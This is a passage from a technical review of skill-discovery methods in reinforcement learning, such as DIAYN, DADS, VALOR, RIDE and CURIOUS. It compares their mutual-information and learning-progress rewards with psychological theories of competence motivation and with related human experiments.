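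They differ, for example, on a track with twelve squares arranged like the hours on a clock. The agent starts on a random square and moves three squares, clockwise with skill 1 and anticlockwise with skill 2. The state is only the agent's position. Both skills visit every square equally often, so the skill can't be inferred from any single square. If the agent finishes at 3 o'clock, it may have come clockwise from 12 or anticlockwise from 6.

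| Method | What must reveal the skill | Are the two directions distinguishable? | What the agent practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational intrinsic control | The final state, with or without the start | Only if the discriminator also sees the start | Reaching a particular place |
| DIAYN | Each state along the way | No | Staying in a region of its own |
| VALOR | The whole path, as a series of changes | Yes | Moving in a recognisable pattern |
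| DADS | Each transition, which must be predictable from the state and the code | Yes | Moving in a way that has predictable results |
| Relative variational intrinsic control | The change from start to finish, but not the final state alone | Yes | Making the same kind of change from any starting point |

An agent trained with DIAYN would abandon the two directions and give each skill half of the clock face.

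### Patterns of movement

Achiam and colleagues designed VALOR to learn behaviours such as moving in a circle, rather than going to a certain place. Its discriminator is a recurrent network that processes the path forwards and backwards. The network receives only the changes between 11 evenly spaced observations. Because of the spacing, it mostly misses rapid jittering. Two skills that stand still in different poses produce the same input, so the agent has to move to earn a reward. The discriminator does not receive the actions, because the agent could otherwise signal its code through them and ignore the environment.

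Achiam and colleagues also found that all of these methods trained poorly with many codes, so they introduced a curriculum. The agent begins with a few codes, and the number grows by about half whenever the discriminator gives the right code a probability of about 0.86. An agent with 8 codes would move on to 13, then 20, then 31. In a simple world with a moving point, one agent learned hundreds of skills this way, though they caution that it may only have been dividing the same behaviours into finer categories.

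When Achiam and colleagues compared VALOR, DIAYN and variational intrinsic control using 64 codes, all three produced a similar range of movement in the simulated robots. DIAYN was somewhat more likely to learn to reach a fixed state and stay there. Its skills also moved the robots less than in the original DIAYN experiments, probably because Achiam and colleagues used a different learning algorithm that handles randomness differently. Some apparent effects of an objective may therefore come from the algorithm that optimises it.

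A test of VALOR's skills on a later task gave a weaker result than DIAYN's test did. A simulated ant with a fixed set of VALOR skills learned to get through a maze only about as well as one that learned everything from scratch.

### Predictable results

Most of these methods use the form of mutual information in which a discriminator guesses the code. DADS uses the other:

I(S′;Z|S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,Z)

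Here S′ is the next state. The first term rewards the agent when different skills do different things from the same state, and the second penalises it when a skill's result is uncertain. DADS replaces the discriminator with a network q(s′|s,z) trained to predict the next state from the current state and the code. The reward is the logarithm of the probability this network gives the observed next state, minus the logarithm of the average probability it gives that state under a sample of other codes. If the transition has probability 0.9 under the true code and 0.3 on average, the reward is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats.

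This discourages some of the stunts that DIAYN produced. The half-cheetah still learned to run in both directions, but flips earned less reward because the landing was hard to predict. The ant rarely turned over, and a simulated humanoid, which falls easily, found stable ways to walk.

After training, the agent can also use the predictor to plan. Given a task, it simulates various sequences of skills, chooses the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out that sequence's first skill and then plans again. Sharma and colleagues used this method to send the ant to goals it had never trained on. The ant got closer to those goals than agents that planned with a model of individual actions, including one that had trained on the same goal.

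Sharma and colleagues found that the same DIAYN skill could take the ant along quite different paths on different attempts, while DADS skills varied much less. A controller that learned to choose among the skills could steer the ant to a goal with DADS skills but not with DIAYN skills, even though both sets had trained on the ant's position alone. Eysenbach and colleagues had used DIAYN to navigate the ant, but their waypoints were the corners of a 4-metre square. Sharma and colleagues set goals up to 15 metres away in each direction, and deviations in the ant's path have more time to accumulate over longer distances.

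This comes closer to an ordinary idea of competence, since we expect competent people to know roughly what their actions will lead to. But favoring predictability can also discourage learning difficult feats. A gymnast learning a somersault, for example, goes through a long period of unpredictable landings.

### The same change from different places

Variational intrinsic control gives the discriminator the trial's starting state, so in principle it can learn skills such as "move left". Baumli and colleagues explain that it tends not to, because the starting state can't improve the discriminator's prediction if the final state already identifies the skill. A large environment has plenty of distinct final states, so the agent can earn the full reward by giving each skill a fixed destination.

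They give the example of picking up a pen on an aeroplane and picking up a ball on a football field. These are in a sense the same skill, yet they end in very different states. To encourage skills of this kind, they train two discriminators. One sees the start and the final state, and the other, q_abs, sees only the final state. The reward is the difference between the probabilities they give to the true code:

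r = q(z|s₀,s_f) − q_abs(z|s_f)

On the clock track, the first discriminator identifies the skill with probability 1 and the second does so only by chance, with probability ½, so the reward is 1 − ½ = ½. A skill that always goes to 3 o'clock gets no reward, because both discriminators identify it with certainty.

In a simulated two-jointed arm, each skill from variational intrinsic control moved the arm to one pose wherever it started, whereas each relative skill turned the joints by a certain amount. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent seldom reached the lower part of the screen during training. When the researchers placed it there, the skills from variational intrinsic control often did nothing, but the relative skills still moved it in particular directions. Results were mixed when relative skills were added as extra actions in six Atari games, but they sped up learning in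 most of them.

Baumli and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed prior draws every skill equally often in every state, including states where the skill makes no sense. For example, an agent with a wall to its left still has to try "move left".

### The agent and its surroundings

An agent can satisfy any of these rewards by moving its own body, since an observer can recognise a pose or a gait without the agent touching anything else. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control*, proposed a related objective that has no skill codes. They split the state in two and maximise

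I(S^a;S^s)

where S^a is the agent's own state, such as the position of a robot's gripper, and S^s is the state of its surroundings, such as the position of a block. If the block never moves, its position has no entropy and the mutual information is zero. The agent earns most when the block's position changes along with the gripper's.

To estimate this quantity, a network learns to give high scores to gripper and block positions that occurred together, and low scores to pairs made by shuffling positions from the same path. In one example, the reward peaked as the gripper lifted the block quickly. It stayed near zero when the gripper wasn't touching the block or was holding it still.

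With this reward alone, a robot arm learned to reach for objects, push them, slide them and pick them up. On the same arm, DIAYN mostly pushed or flicked the object and rarely picked it up. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DIAYN learns nothing about the object until the arm happens to touch it, which is rare at first. After training with their reward first and then with DIAYN, the arm picked up the object and carried it to different places depending on the skill code.

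The designer must specify which variables belong to the agent and which object matters, so the method requires more prior knowledge than DIAYN. Because mutual information is symmetric, a gripper that followed a rolling ball would also score well, even if it had no effect on the ball.

### Where the behaviours come from

As robots become more complex, their skills can differ in more ways that nobody would find interesting. Achiam and colleagues tried their methods on a simulated toddler with 335 state variables. After 15,000 rounds of training it had learned only 40 behaviours, all very unnatural, and none was a normal crawl or walk. A simulated hand did better. It learned to point and to bring its thumb and forefinger together, but it also learned to splay its fingers in ways that would hurt a person.

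Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* that mutual information mainly determines "which behavior should belong to which latent code". They attribute the behaviours themselves, in DIAYN, to random exploration. Other methods get behaviours from other sources, such as the recorded reference motions that *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) combines with DIAYN's objective.

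This explains why the arm rarely picked anything up, but it doesn't hold in every case. In Gregor and colleagues' world of movable blocks, the reward did lead to new behaviour. After the agent came into contact with a block by chance, it learned to push the blocks because doing so gave it more distinguishable outcomes.

Rho and colleagues train skills through competitive games. Two simulated robots fight or play air hockey, each using five or six skills. The policy that carries out the skills receives the game's reward plus a small DIAYN-style reward. The discriminator's input describes only the robot's own body, so a skill has to be recognisable whatever the opponent does. A humanoid trained to box this way learned separate skills for walking, guarding and punching, and people could then steer it through a maze by choosing among them.

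To measure diversity, the researchers had an AI model describe videos of each skill and compared the descriptions, giving no credit for movements that had no clear meaning. On the ant and the humanoid, their skills scored about twice as high as the best of DIAYN, DADS and METRA, a later method based on distances between states. The comparison favours their method because it had a game to learn from, so the result mostly measures how much a purpose adds to a reward for making skills recognisable.

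## The view that the reward models a motive for competence

Self-determination theory describes what satisfies the need for competence and what happens to people who go without it, but it has no detailed account of the mental process in between. Deci sketched one in 1980, in which a person senses a chance to satisfy a need, picks a goal, and keeps acting and checking the result until they reach it. Deterding and colleagues note that nobody later formalised or tested the sketch, and that recent statements of the theory leave it out.

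They suggest borrowing from reinforcement learning, where researchers have to specify such processes in enough detail for a machine to run them. Lintunen and colleagues have taken this suggestion furthest. They want candidate models precise enough for experiments to rule out, and they include variational intrinsic control and DIAYN among them. They don't infer that people use an algorithm because it works in a machine.

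### Four facets of competence

Anyone who models competence first has to decide which sense of the word to model. In the 2024 preprint *Why Self-Determination Theory Needs Computational Modelling*, Deterding and colleagues distinguish four facets in the theory's definitions of competence: effectance, skill use, task performance and capacity growth. They divide three of these into two parts each, and Lintunen and colleagues match every part with an existing method.

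| Facet | What a person notices | Matching method |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Their action has consequences, intended or not | RIDE |
| Skill use | There is an opportunity to use a skill | Variational intrinsic control, or learning progress |
| Skill use | They are using a particular skill | DIAYN |
| Task performance | They are doing well at something they set out to do | RIG |
| Task performance | They are doing well enough to need a certain level of skill | CURIOUS |
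| Capacity growth | A skill is getting stronger | Learning progress |
| Capacity growth | They have more skills than before | Variational intrinsic control |

RIG rewards an agent for getting closer to goals it has imagined, and CURIOUS uses learning progress to choose among kinds of goal.

One facet of competence can occur without another. Players of very difficult video games report that they are learning even as they die repeatedly, which is growth without good performance. Other players report feeling highly competent when the game guarantees their success, though they may be learning nothing.

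Deterding and colleagues use a small model to show how much the choice of facet matters. If s(t) is a person's degree of success on attempt t, satisfaction could equal s(t) or the improvement s(t) − s(t−1). Suppose someone improves from 0.90 to 0.95 on an easy task and from 0.1 to 0.3 on a hard one. The easy task is more satisfying under the first formula (0.95 against 0.3), and the hard task is more satisfying under the second (0.2 against 0.05). Someone who maximised performance would always pick the easiest task available, while someone who maximised growth would pick the hardest task they could learn and leave it once the gains shrank.

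Standard questionnaires mostly measure task performance, with items such as "I think I did pretty well at this activity". The three general-purpose scales that Deterding and colleagues examined have only one item about learning new skills and none about whether people noticed their actions having effects. Existing questionnaire data would therefore be a poor test of a model of effectance or skill use.

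### Effectance and the size of a change

For effectance, Lintunen and colleagues chose a method from outside the mutual-information family. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward an agent for the size of the change that follows its action:

r = ‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)‖ / √N(s_{t+1})

Here φ(s) is a learned summary of the state. One network learns to guess the agent's action from the summaries before and after it, and another learns to predict the next summary from the current one and the action. Neither task requires the summary to include details that the agent can't influence, such as static on a television screen. N is the number of times the agent has visited the new state during the current trial. Dividing by √N stops the agent from repeatedly collecting the full reward by going back and forth between two very different states. If opening a door changes the summary by 2 units,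 the agent receives a reward of 2 the first time it reaches the resulting state and 2/√4 = 1 the fourth time.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel designed the method for exploring grid worlds whose layout changes every trial. Of the methods they compared, only this one solved the hardest tasks, and it gave agents more reward for interacting with objects they could control. Lintunen and colleagues think the method fits effectance because the top of the fraction measures the agent's own impact and the bottom makes familiar results less rewarding.

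Effectance requires only that an action has an effect, whereas the skill-discovery reward requires different skills to have different effects. Suppose an agent has two skills that both switch on the same lamp. Each causes a large change, so RIDE rewards both. But an observer who sees the lit lamp can't tell which skill the agent used, so the mutual information is zero. Two skills that hold an arm in slightly different positions can earn the full mutual-information reward while changing almost nothing.

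### Opportunities and range

The reward in variational intrinsic control is

r = log q(z|s₀,s_f) − log p(z|s₀)

where q is the discriminator and p the skill prior. Lintunen and colleagues match this method to noticing an opportunity because the agent draws skills from a prior that can depend on the starting state, and it comes to favour the skills that earn more there.

For example, suppose an agent has four skills: kick, wait, walk left and walk right. Next to a ball, each has a different result. If the agent chooses them equally often and the discriminator is accurate, each earns a reward of log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. On an empty floor, kicking and waiting both change nothing, so the discriminator gives each a probability of ½ and each earns only 1 bit. The agent therefore learns to kick less often when there is no ball, much as a person sees a ball as a chance to kick something. This is probably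 where the reward most naturally matches a motive for competence, although an "opportunity" here is only a chance to do something recognisable, whether or not it is worth doing.

The other match concerns the term −log p(z|s₀), which is larger for skills the agent rarely chooses. The term averages 0.47 bits if the agent draws two skills with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 bit if it draws them equally often. Lintunen and colleagues interpret this as a motive to maintain or enlarge a repertoire. They contrast it with a 2004 system by Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez, which adds a new skill whenever something noteworthy happens, such as a light coming on. That system's repertoire also grows, but the agent gets no reward for the growth itself.

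Both matches depend on a learned prior, which most later methods don't use. With a fixed, uniform prior, −log p is the same for every skill, so it can't encourage variety. The agent still has a reason to widen its range, because separating two skills that used to have the same result raises log q. The match with range therefore still holds, though not for the reason Lintunen and colleagues give. The match with opportunity fails, because the agent will try to kick just as often when the floor is empty.

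The reward matches even range only loosely, because capacity growth means noticing a gain, while the reward depends on the skills the agent has now. An agent with 30 fully distinguishable skills receives 3.4 nats per trial whether it learned the last of them yesterday or a year ago.

### Noticing that a skill is in use

DIAYN's reward depends on log q(z|s), which is higher when the discriminator assigns more probability to the skill the agent is using. Lintunen and colleagues match this term to noticing that one is using a particular capacity, since the reward is highest when the discriminator can always identify the skill.

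But the agent doesn't need a discriminator to know which skill it is using, because the skill code is an input to its policy. The discriminator adds information about whether the skill has a recognisable effect on the world. This is closer to expressing one's capacities, and Ryan and Deci's definitions of competence mention opportunities to express them as well as to exercise them. Someone practising on an electric keyboard with the volume off knows which piece they are playing, but a discriminator that could only listen would do no better than chance at identifying it until the player turned the volume up.

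A further difficulty is that the 2026 journal version of Deterding and colleagues' analysis no longer lists skill use separately. It names "at least three" facets: effectance, task performance and capacity growth. On this shorter list, DIAYN has no facet of its own, and variational intrinsic control keeps only its match with range. The two mutual-information methods fit skill use best, and its place in the theory is the least secure, although "at least" leaves room for it to return.

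A better argument for keeping them starts with Lintunen and colleagues' point that an agent has to be able to tell its skills apart before it can notice that it is using one, performing it well or improving at it. Self-determination theory does not state this requirement, which becomes obvious only when someone tries to write the algorithm. The skill reward could then model how a person or an animal first comes to have distinct skills.

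This would give the reward a place in a theory of competence, though perhaps not as the motive. People have to tell letters apart to enjoy a novel, but they don't enjoy it because they like telling letters apart.

### Control and curiosity

Anyone who holds the competence view must also distinguish the skill reward from curiosity, another common inspiration for intrinsic rewards. Gregor and colleagues contrast their objective with rewards for learning a better model of the world, measured by how much more compactly the agent can describe its experience after learning. They write that their primary goal is "not to understand or predict the observations but to control the environment", and argue that trying to understand everything could distract an agent and leave it with less control. Many reinforcement-learning agents already act well without such a model, because they learn how much reward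 to expect from an action without learning to predict what they will see next.

The standard illustration is a television showing random static. An agent rewarded for seeing unexpected things may watch it indefinitely, because it can never predict the next image. The static contains no information about which skill the agent is using, so an agent rewarded for distinguishable skills gets no reward for watching it.

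This groups the skill reward with White's feeling of efficacy, which comes from having an effect. But White thought effectance appeared most typically in exploration and in play with objects, where having effects and finding things out go together.

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, argue that empowerment and causal learning are connected in principle. They start from the interventionist account of causation, in which X is a cause of Y if changing X would change Y. An agent that finds actions with predictable and varied results is therefore finding causes. An infant who discovers that moving a stick moves whatever it touches has learned a causal fact and can later use the stick to pull a toy closer. Yiu and colleagues conclude that an agent with a more accurate causal model necessarily has more empowerment, and that gaining empowerment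 improves its causal model, even if the model is only implicit.

The two positions are compatible if "understanding" means different things in each. In Gregor and colleagues' test with handwritten digits, the agent learned which action changed which digit, which is causal knowledge, without needing to predict the handwriting. Their distinction between controlling the world and predicting everything in it holds, but control still requires some grasp of cause and effect, even if only as a policy that works.

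### Boredom and the choice of what to practise

The skill reward differs most from White's motive in how it treats novelty. Deci and Ryan accepted this part of White's account, writing in 1985 that "boredom soon sets in when one merely exercises the same skill over and over". The mutual-information reward does not decline when an agent repeats a skill, and in practice the discriminator gives low rewards for new states, which discourages the agent from seeking them.

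Lintunen and colleagues regard RIDE as a simple model of the novelty condition, but it captures only part of that condition. The visit count resets with each trial, so a door that has become less rewarding in one trial brings the full reward again in the next. Raileanu and Rocktäschel say that their reward has the advantage of not diminishing over training, but the interest White described does fade. A count kept over the agent's whole life would fit White's description better, though it would be less useful in worlds where the agent rarely sees the same state twice.

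DIAYN's way of choosing skills is also implausible as psychology. Its agent draws every skill with equal probability, so it practises falling over as often as running, however well it already does either. Lintunen and colleagues concede that this isn't an intuitive model of how people choose goals, except perhaps when they have no prior information. However, the uniform draw determines only which skill the agent practises, so a defender of the competence view could replace it and keep the reward.

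In *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) describe an agent that favours skills whose practice has recently made the whole set easier to tell apart. Suppose there are two skills, and while the agent practises the first, the discriminator's probability for it rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The error for each skill falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so practising the first skill gets a score of 0.3. Later, when the probability rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the score is only 0.01 and the agent tends to practise something else.

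They trained 20 skills in each of three simulated environments. The choice of skills did not collapse, as it did with the learned prior from variational intrinsic control. After 100 rounds of training on the half-cheetah, the skills were easier to tell apart than those learned with uniform choice, although both methods eventually produced distinguishable skills. The experiments were a small proof of concept, but they show that an agent can turn away from skills it has mastered without giving up the mutual-information reward. However, only the choice of skill behaves like White's fading interest, because mastery does not reduce the reward for performing a skill once the agent has chosen it.

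### Evidence from people

Lintunen and colleagues call for studies of their proposed models in humans and machines. The closest human evidence concerns empowerment, not the skill reward.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, had adults and children play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective or visible score. The researchers calculated three quantities from each person's play: the variety of states visited (entropy), the novelty of the transitions experienced (information gain), and empowerment. They calculated empowerment by summing, over all situations, the maximum mutual information between a single action and the next state.

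People who achieved more in the game had higher entropy and empowerment, but not reliably higher information gain. The researchers suggest that a player can gain plenty of information by trying many actions that have no effect. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so they propose that variety matters more early in exploration and control more later.

These results support control more than one measure of curiosity, but they don't show that the players were seeking control. Some of the correlation may come from how the researchers calculated empowerment. They summed it over situations, and a player's inventory partly defined each situation, so a player who collected more things had more situations to sum over. The study also measured single actions rather than skills, and none of the artificial agents trained on an empowerment reward.

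Yiu and colleagues found in experiments that children and adults are sensitive to how controllable and how variable an outcome is when they look for causes. People therefore seem able to track something like the two components of mutual information, reliability and variety. But the participants used these cues to infer causes, which is not evidence that they enjoy control for its own sake.

Deterding and colleagues cite another study, in which people chose freely among tasks in an online game. The model that best fitted their choices combined task performance, capacity growth and reduction of uncertainty, none of which is the facet matched with DIAYN.

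A direct test would have to separate distinguishable effects from large or novel ones. Researchers could, for example, give people two switches that light the same lamp and two more that light different lamps of equal brightness. If effectance depends only on causing a change, both pairs should be about equally interesting once the novelty wears off. If people are motivated by something like the skill-discovery reward, they should prefer the pair that lights different lamps.

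## The view that competence requires progress and chosen goals

Many psychologists and roboticists think a motive for competence responds to how well people are doing at goals they have set themselves, and especially to whether they are improving. Suppose a pianist knows 20 tunes so well that any listener can name each one within a few notes. These researchers would expect the pianist to get bored and try something harder. If competence motivation were a reward for distinguishable skills, playing the same tunes would satisfy the pianist as much next year as today.

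### Predicting and achieving

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, give this account a computational form, using a typology of intrinsic rewards that they first published in 2007. They sort the rewards by what a robot compares. In knowledge-based motivation, the robot compares what it expected to perceive with what it did perceive, so it might seek out surprises. In competence-based motivation, it compares a goal it has set with what it achieved. (A smaller category, morphological motivation, covers relations among signals that arrive together, such as a sound and a movement that keep time.)

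The ability to predict something doesn't guarantee the ability to change it. For example, a robot may predict exactly when a ball will roll off a table and still be unable to catch it.

Oudeyer and Kaplan's competence-based models work on two time scales. On the slower one, the robot chooses a goal, which is a set of sensor readings, such as those it would have with its gripper at a certain point. On the faster one, a "know-how" module picks actions to reach the goal until it succeeds or runs out of time. The robot then measures the distance between the goal and the result and computes a reward from it. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learns to choose the goals that bring the most reward over time.

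They propose two reward rules, in which C is a constant:

r = C × d_now

r = C × (d_previous − d_now)

The incompetence rule rewards the robot for choosing the goals it does worst at. The progress rule rewards improvement since the last attempt at the same goal. Suppose the gripper misses one point by 10 cm and then by 6 cm, and always misses another point, which is out of reach, by 50 cm. With C = 1, the incompetence rule now gives a reward of 6 for the reachable point and 50 for the unreachable one, so the robot keeps trying for the unreachable one. The progress rule gives 4 for the reachable point and 0 for the unreachable one.

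Oudeyer and Kaplan present the progress rule as a model of flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for the pleasure of an activity that is neither too easy nor too hard. A designer could instead set upper and lower limits on difficulty, but would have to tune them by hand and might have to change them as the robot improved. The progress rule needs no such limits, because the goals on which the robot is improving are roughly those of the right difficulty.

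Measuring progress requires comparing attempts at the same task. If a robot stops trying to predict how a leaf will move in the wind and turns to a blank wall, its prediction errors drop sharply, although it has learned nothing.

Oudeyer and Kaplan class empowerment as knowledge-based, along with novelty and surprise. DIAYN came a decade later and is harder to classify. Its discriminator makes predictions, which suggests that it is knowledge-based too. But Lintunen and colleagues define a goal as any variable that selects which reward function the agent tries to maximise, and DIAYN's skill code does this. By this definition, a DIAYN agent sets itself a goal, acts, and receives a reward for how well the result matches that goal.

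The difficulty is that a DIAYN agent's goal has no content in advance. If skill 7 looks too much like skill 8, the agent can legitimately fix the problem by turning skill 7 into something else, whereas a gripper that misses its target has failed and can't succeed by moving the target.

### How CURIOUS chooses what to practise

In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) built an agent that uses progress to choose its goals. It controls a simulated robot arm in front of two cubes and has four kinds of goal: moving the gripper to a point, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, placing a cube at a point that may be in the air, and stacking one cube on the other. The agent chooses a kind of goal, then draws a specific target at random.

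In about one attempt in ten, the agent tests itself on a random kind of goal. Its competence C at that kind is the proportion of successes in the last 300 tests, and its learning progress LP is the change in C since 300 tests earlier. The probability of choosing kind i out of N is

p_i = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LP_i| / Σ |LP_j|

where the sum runs over all kinds j, and ε, which Colas and colleagues set to 0.4, is the share of choices made at random. For three kinds of goal, one mastered, one impossible and one improving, the rule might give these results:

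| Kind of goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Improving | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

Each kind gets 0.4/3 ≈ 0.13 from the random share, and the improving kind also gets the remaining 0.6. The random share matters because a goal the agent cannot learn now may become learnable once the agent has other skills.

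The formula uses the absolute value of progress, so a decline in success also makes practice more likely. If success on the mastered kind later fell from 0.98 to 0.88 while the improving kind gained another 0.20, their probabilities of being practiced would become 0.33 and 0.53.

In the five runs that Colas and colleagues show, the arm always learned to reach first and to push second. It then learned to place and stack in either order, or together. A few lucky successes at one of these tasks raised the measured progress on that task, which led to more practice and then more successes.

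The rule also helped agents recover a lost skill. Colas and colleagues shifted the agent's perception of one cube partway through training, which ruined its ability to push that cube. Agents that chose by progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 trials, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose at random.

Another test included up to seven kinds of impossible goal, with cubes that moved randomly out of reach. With four achievable kinds and seven impossible ones, an agent choosing at random wastes 7/11, or 64%, of its attempts. An agent using the progress rule wastes only 0.4 × 7/11, or 25%, if it measures no progress on the impossible kinds. As expected, the rule's advantage over random choice grew with the number of impossible kinds.

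The measure responds slowly because it averages over hundreds of tests, and Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their agent keeps practising some goals after mastering them. The agent can also choose only from a list of goals that the researchers wrote, and they also wrote the test of success for each goal.

### A new skill for each surprise

An earlier system came closer to finding its own goals. In *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, Barto, Singh and Chentanez took from White the idea that an animal needs broad competence before it can be autonomous. They also held that an intrinsic reward "should diminish with continued repetition of the activity that generates it".

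Their agent lives in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing. The agent can move an eye, a hand and a marker, and it can use an object when its eye and hand are both on it. The designers specified in advance that changes in light and sound are salient, meaning worth noticing.

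Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the algorithm. When a salient event happens for the first time, such as the light coming on, the agent creates a skill for bringing it about and a model that predicts the skill's results. Each time the event occurs, the agent receives

r = τ × (1 − P)

where τ is a constant and P is roughly the probability that the model gave the event. With τ = 1, the reward is 1 if the model gave the event no chance, and 0.1 once P has reached 0.9. The agent keeps repeating a new event while it is still surprising, and this practice improves both the skill and the model. The reward shrinks as a result, and the agent gets "bored", as Singh and colleagues put it, and moves on.

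The agent first learned to switch the light on and off. An agent with no learned skills must take 14 actions in the right order to make the monkey cry out, but one that can already work the light, the music and the bell needs only to combine those skills. The agent learned the harder skills relatively quickly once it had the simpler ones. It kept using the light switch long after the light had stopped being rewarding, because it needed the switch for the music and the monkey.

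Oudeyer and Kaplan class this reward as knowledge-based because it measures a prediction error, even though the behavior looks like a child mastering one toy after another. The difference shows up with events the agent can't control. Suppose another bell rang by itself, at random, about once every 100 steps. The model discounts more distant events, and at a discount of 1% per step, P would settle at about 0.5. Each ring would then keep giving about half the original reward indefinitely, although the agent had nothing left to learn, while a reward for progress would fall to zero.

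### A reward that does not fade

The main objection to the skill-discovery reward is that it continues after learning has stopped. A DIAYN agent with N perfectly distinct skills still receives a reward of log N at every step, or 3.0 nats for 20 skills, without improving at anything.

An agent can instead be rewarded for its progress at a goal. If its success rate in successive rounds of practice is 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.95, its rewards are 0.4, 0.4, 0.15 and 0. They add up to 0.95, its final success rate minus its initial one. The total for a single goal can never exceed 1, however long the agent practises, so it has to take up new goals to keep getting reward.

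(This limit depends on counting losses as negative. If the reward were the absolute value of progress, an agent could let its success fall from 0.95 to 0.45, build it up again and collect a reward of 1 for getting nowhere.)

The contrast is smaller than it appears from these figures. Lintunen and colleagues omit the constant log N from DIAYN's reward, so a perfectly distinct skill receives 0 at every step and any other skill receives less. Omitting the constant doesn't change behaviour in trials of fixed length, so the steady 3.0 nats are partly a result of including it.

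CURIOUS uses progress to choose which goals the agent practises and which stored experiences it learns from, not to reward its actions. The policy receives 0 when it meets a goal and −1 when it does not, so a mastered goal continues to bring the maximum reward, as in DIAYN. The difference is that CURIOUS turns to other goals after mastering one, whereas DIAYN draws its skills with equal probability throughout training. The objection therefore applies more to how DIAYN chooses what to practise than to its reward.

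### Progress at being distinguishable

Defenders of the skill reward can also point out that it rises as the agent improves. With 20 skills, it climbs from zero, when the discriminator is guessing at random, towards 3.0 nats per step. But the agent is rewarded for the level it has reached, not for the rise, which may come from the discriminator alone as it learns to recognise skills that haven't changed.

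Diversity progress, a goal-selection method from Lintunen and colleagues, combines the two accounts more directly. It keeps the skill reward and uses progress to choose which skill to practise. The discriminator assigns each skill a probability, and its error for that skill is the difference between this probability and the correct value, which is 1 for the skill in use and 0 for every other skill. Diversity progress is the average fall in these errors across all the skills.

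Suppose there are five skills, and while the agent practises one of them, the discriminator's probability for that skill rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The error for that skill falls by 0.3. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the errors for the other four also fall by 0.3 in total, and the average fall across all five skills is 0.6/5 = 0.12.

A temperature setting determines how strongly the agent favours skills with high scores. Lintunen and colleagues tested temperatures of 0.1 and 0.3. If the other four skills score zero, the agent chooses the improving one 45% of the time at 0.1 and 27% at 0.3.

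The average is meant to give a skill credit for making the whole set easier to tell apart. But the example shows that if both measurements come from practice of the same skill, the score depends only on how much better the discriminator recognises that skill. With n skills, the score is always 2/n times the rise in the probability the discriminator assigns to that skill. The method is therefore closer to CURIOUS than it first appears, except that success means the discriminator recognises the skill, rather than the agent reaches a target.

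In one run with five half-cheetah skills, the agent largely ignored a skill that was hard to distinguish at first. It returned to that skill once progress on others slowed, and eventually practised it about as much as the rest. The progress account describes this kind of self-organised practice.

However, once all the agent's skills are distinct, every score is zero and it chooses among them equally, as DIAYN does from the start. To make further progress, it would need new skills to learn. The curriculum that Achiam and colleagues devised for VALOR adds new codes when the discriminator is doing well, though they warned that the agent may only be dividing its old behaviours more finely. An agent that combined the two methods would be motivated to progress, but only in making its skills recognisable.

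### What people choose

Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, studied how people choose their own goals. They had 175 undergraduates play an online game with 144 rounds. In each round, players picked one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe, an ordered sequence of two or four ingredients. A flask filled up if the guess was right and stayed empty if it was wrong. Players received no other reward for success.

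Ordinary learning progress is of little use in this game, because a player who has failed nine times shows no improvement. But a two-ingredient potion has only 12 possible recipes, so nine different failed attempts leave three to try. Molinaro and colleagues call this hidden advance "latent learning progress". They measured it by the fraction of recipes a player had not yet tried, and set it to zero once the player had found the right one.

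They then compared models of how players chose. Every model included the player's success rate with each potion. The model that added latent progress accounted for 63% of players, and a version that also included whether potions shared parts of their recipes accounted for another 22%. The model that added ordinary learning progress accounted for 12%, and the model with success rate alone accounted for almost none. On average, people preferred potions they had not yet learned to make, especially those with few recipes left to try.

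This supports the idea that people look for something still to achieve and leave goals they have mastered. It is weaker evidence for learning progress as CURIOUS defines it, because the latent measure is the distance that remains, not a rate of improvement. The players may have liked finishing what they had almost finished. The researchers also designed the game to separate the two measures, giving each potion a single recipe and always providing accurate feedback, so one success was enough to learn a recipe. Ordinary progress may matter more for motor skills, which improve gradually. Molinaro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which both performance and ordinary learning progress influenced people's choices among four learning activities of different difficulty.

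Eight players kept making the few potions they already knew instead of moving on. They succeeded 67% of the time when they could choose the potion, but only 46% in a later test on all the potions. Some other players, after learning every recipe, switched back and forth among the potions as if to check that they still remembered them. Seeking progress alone would not explain this switching, although the random choices in CURIOUS serve the same purpose.

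None of the models included a reward for distinguishable results, so the experiment did not compare the two accounts directly. Such a reward would also encourage a player to learn most of the recipes, because failed attempts at different potions all leave the same empty flask. But the player could stop after learning five. Each of those potions would have its own colour and an empty flask would reliably identify the sixth choice, so all six would already be distinguishable. A player who wanted to make the sixth potion would still need to learn its recipe.

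### Goals from outside the menu

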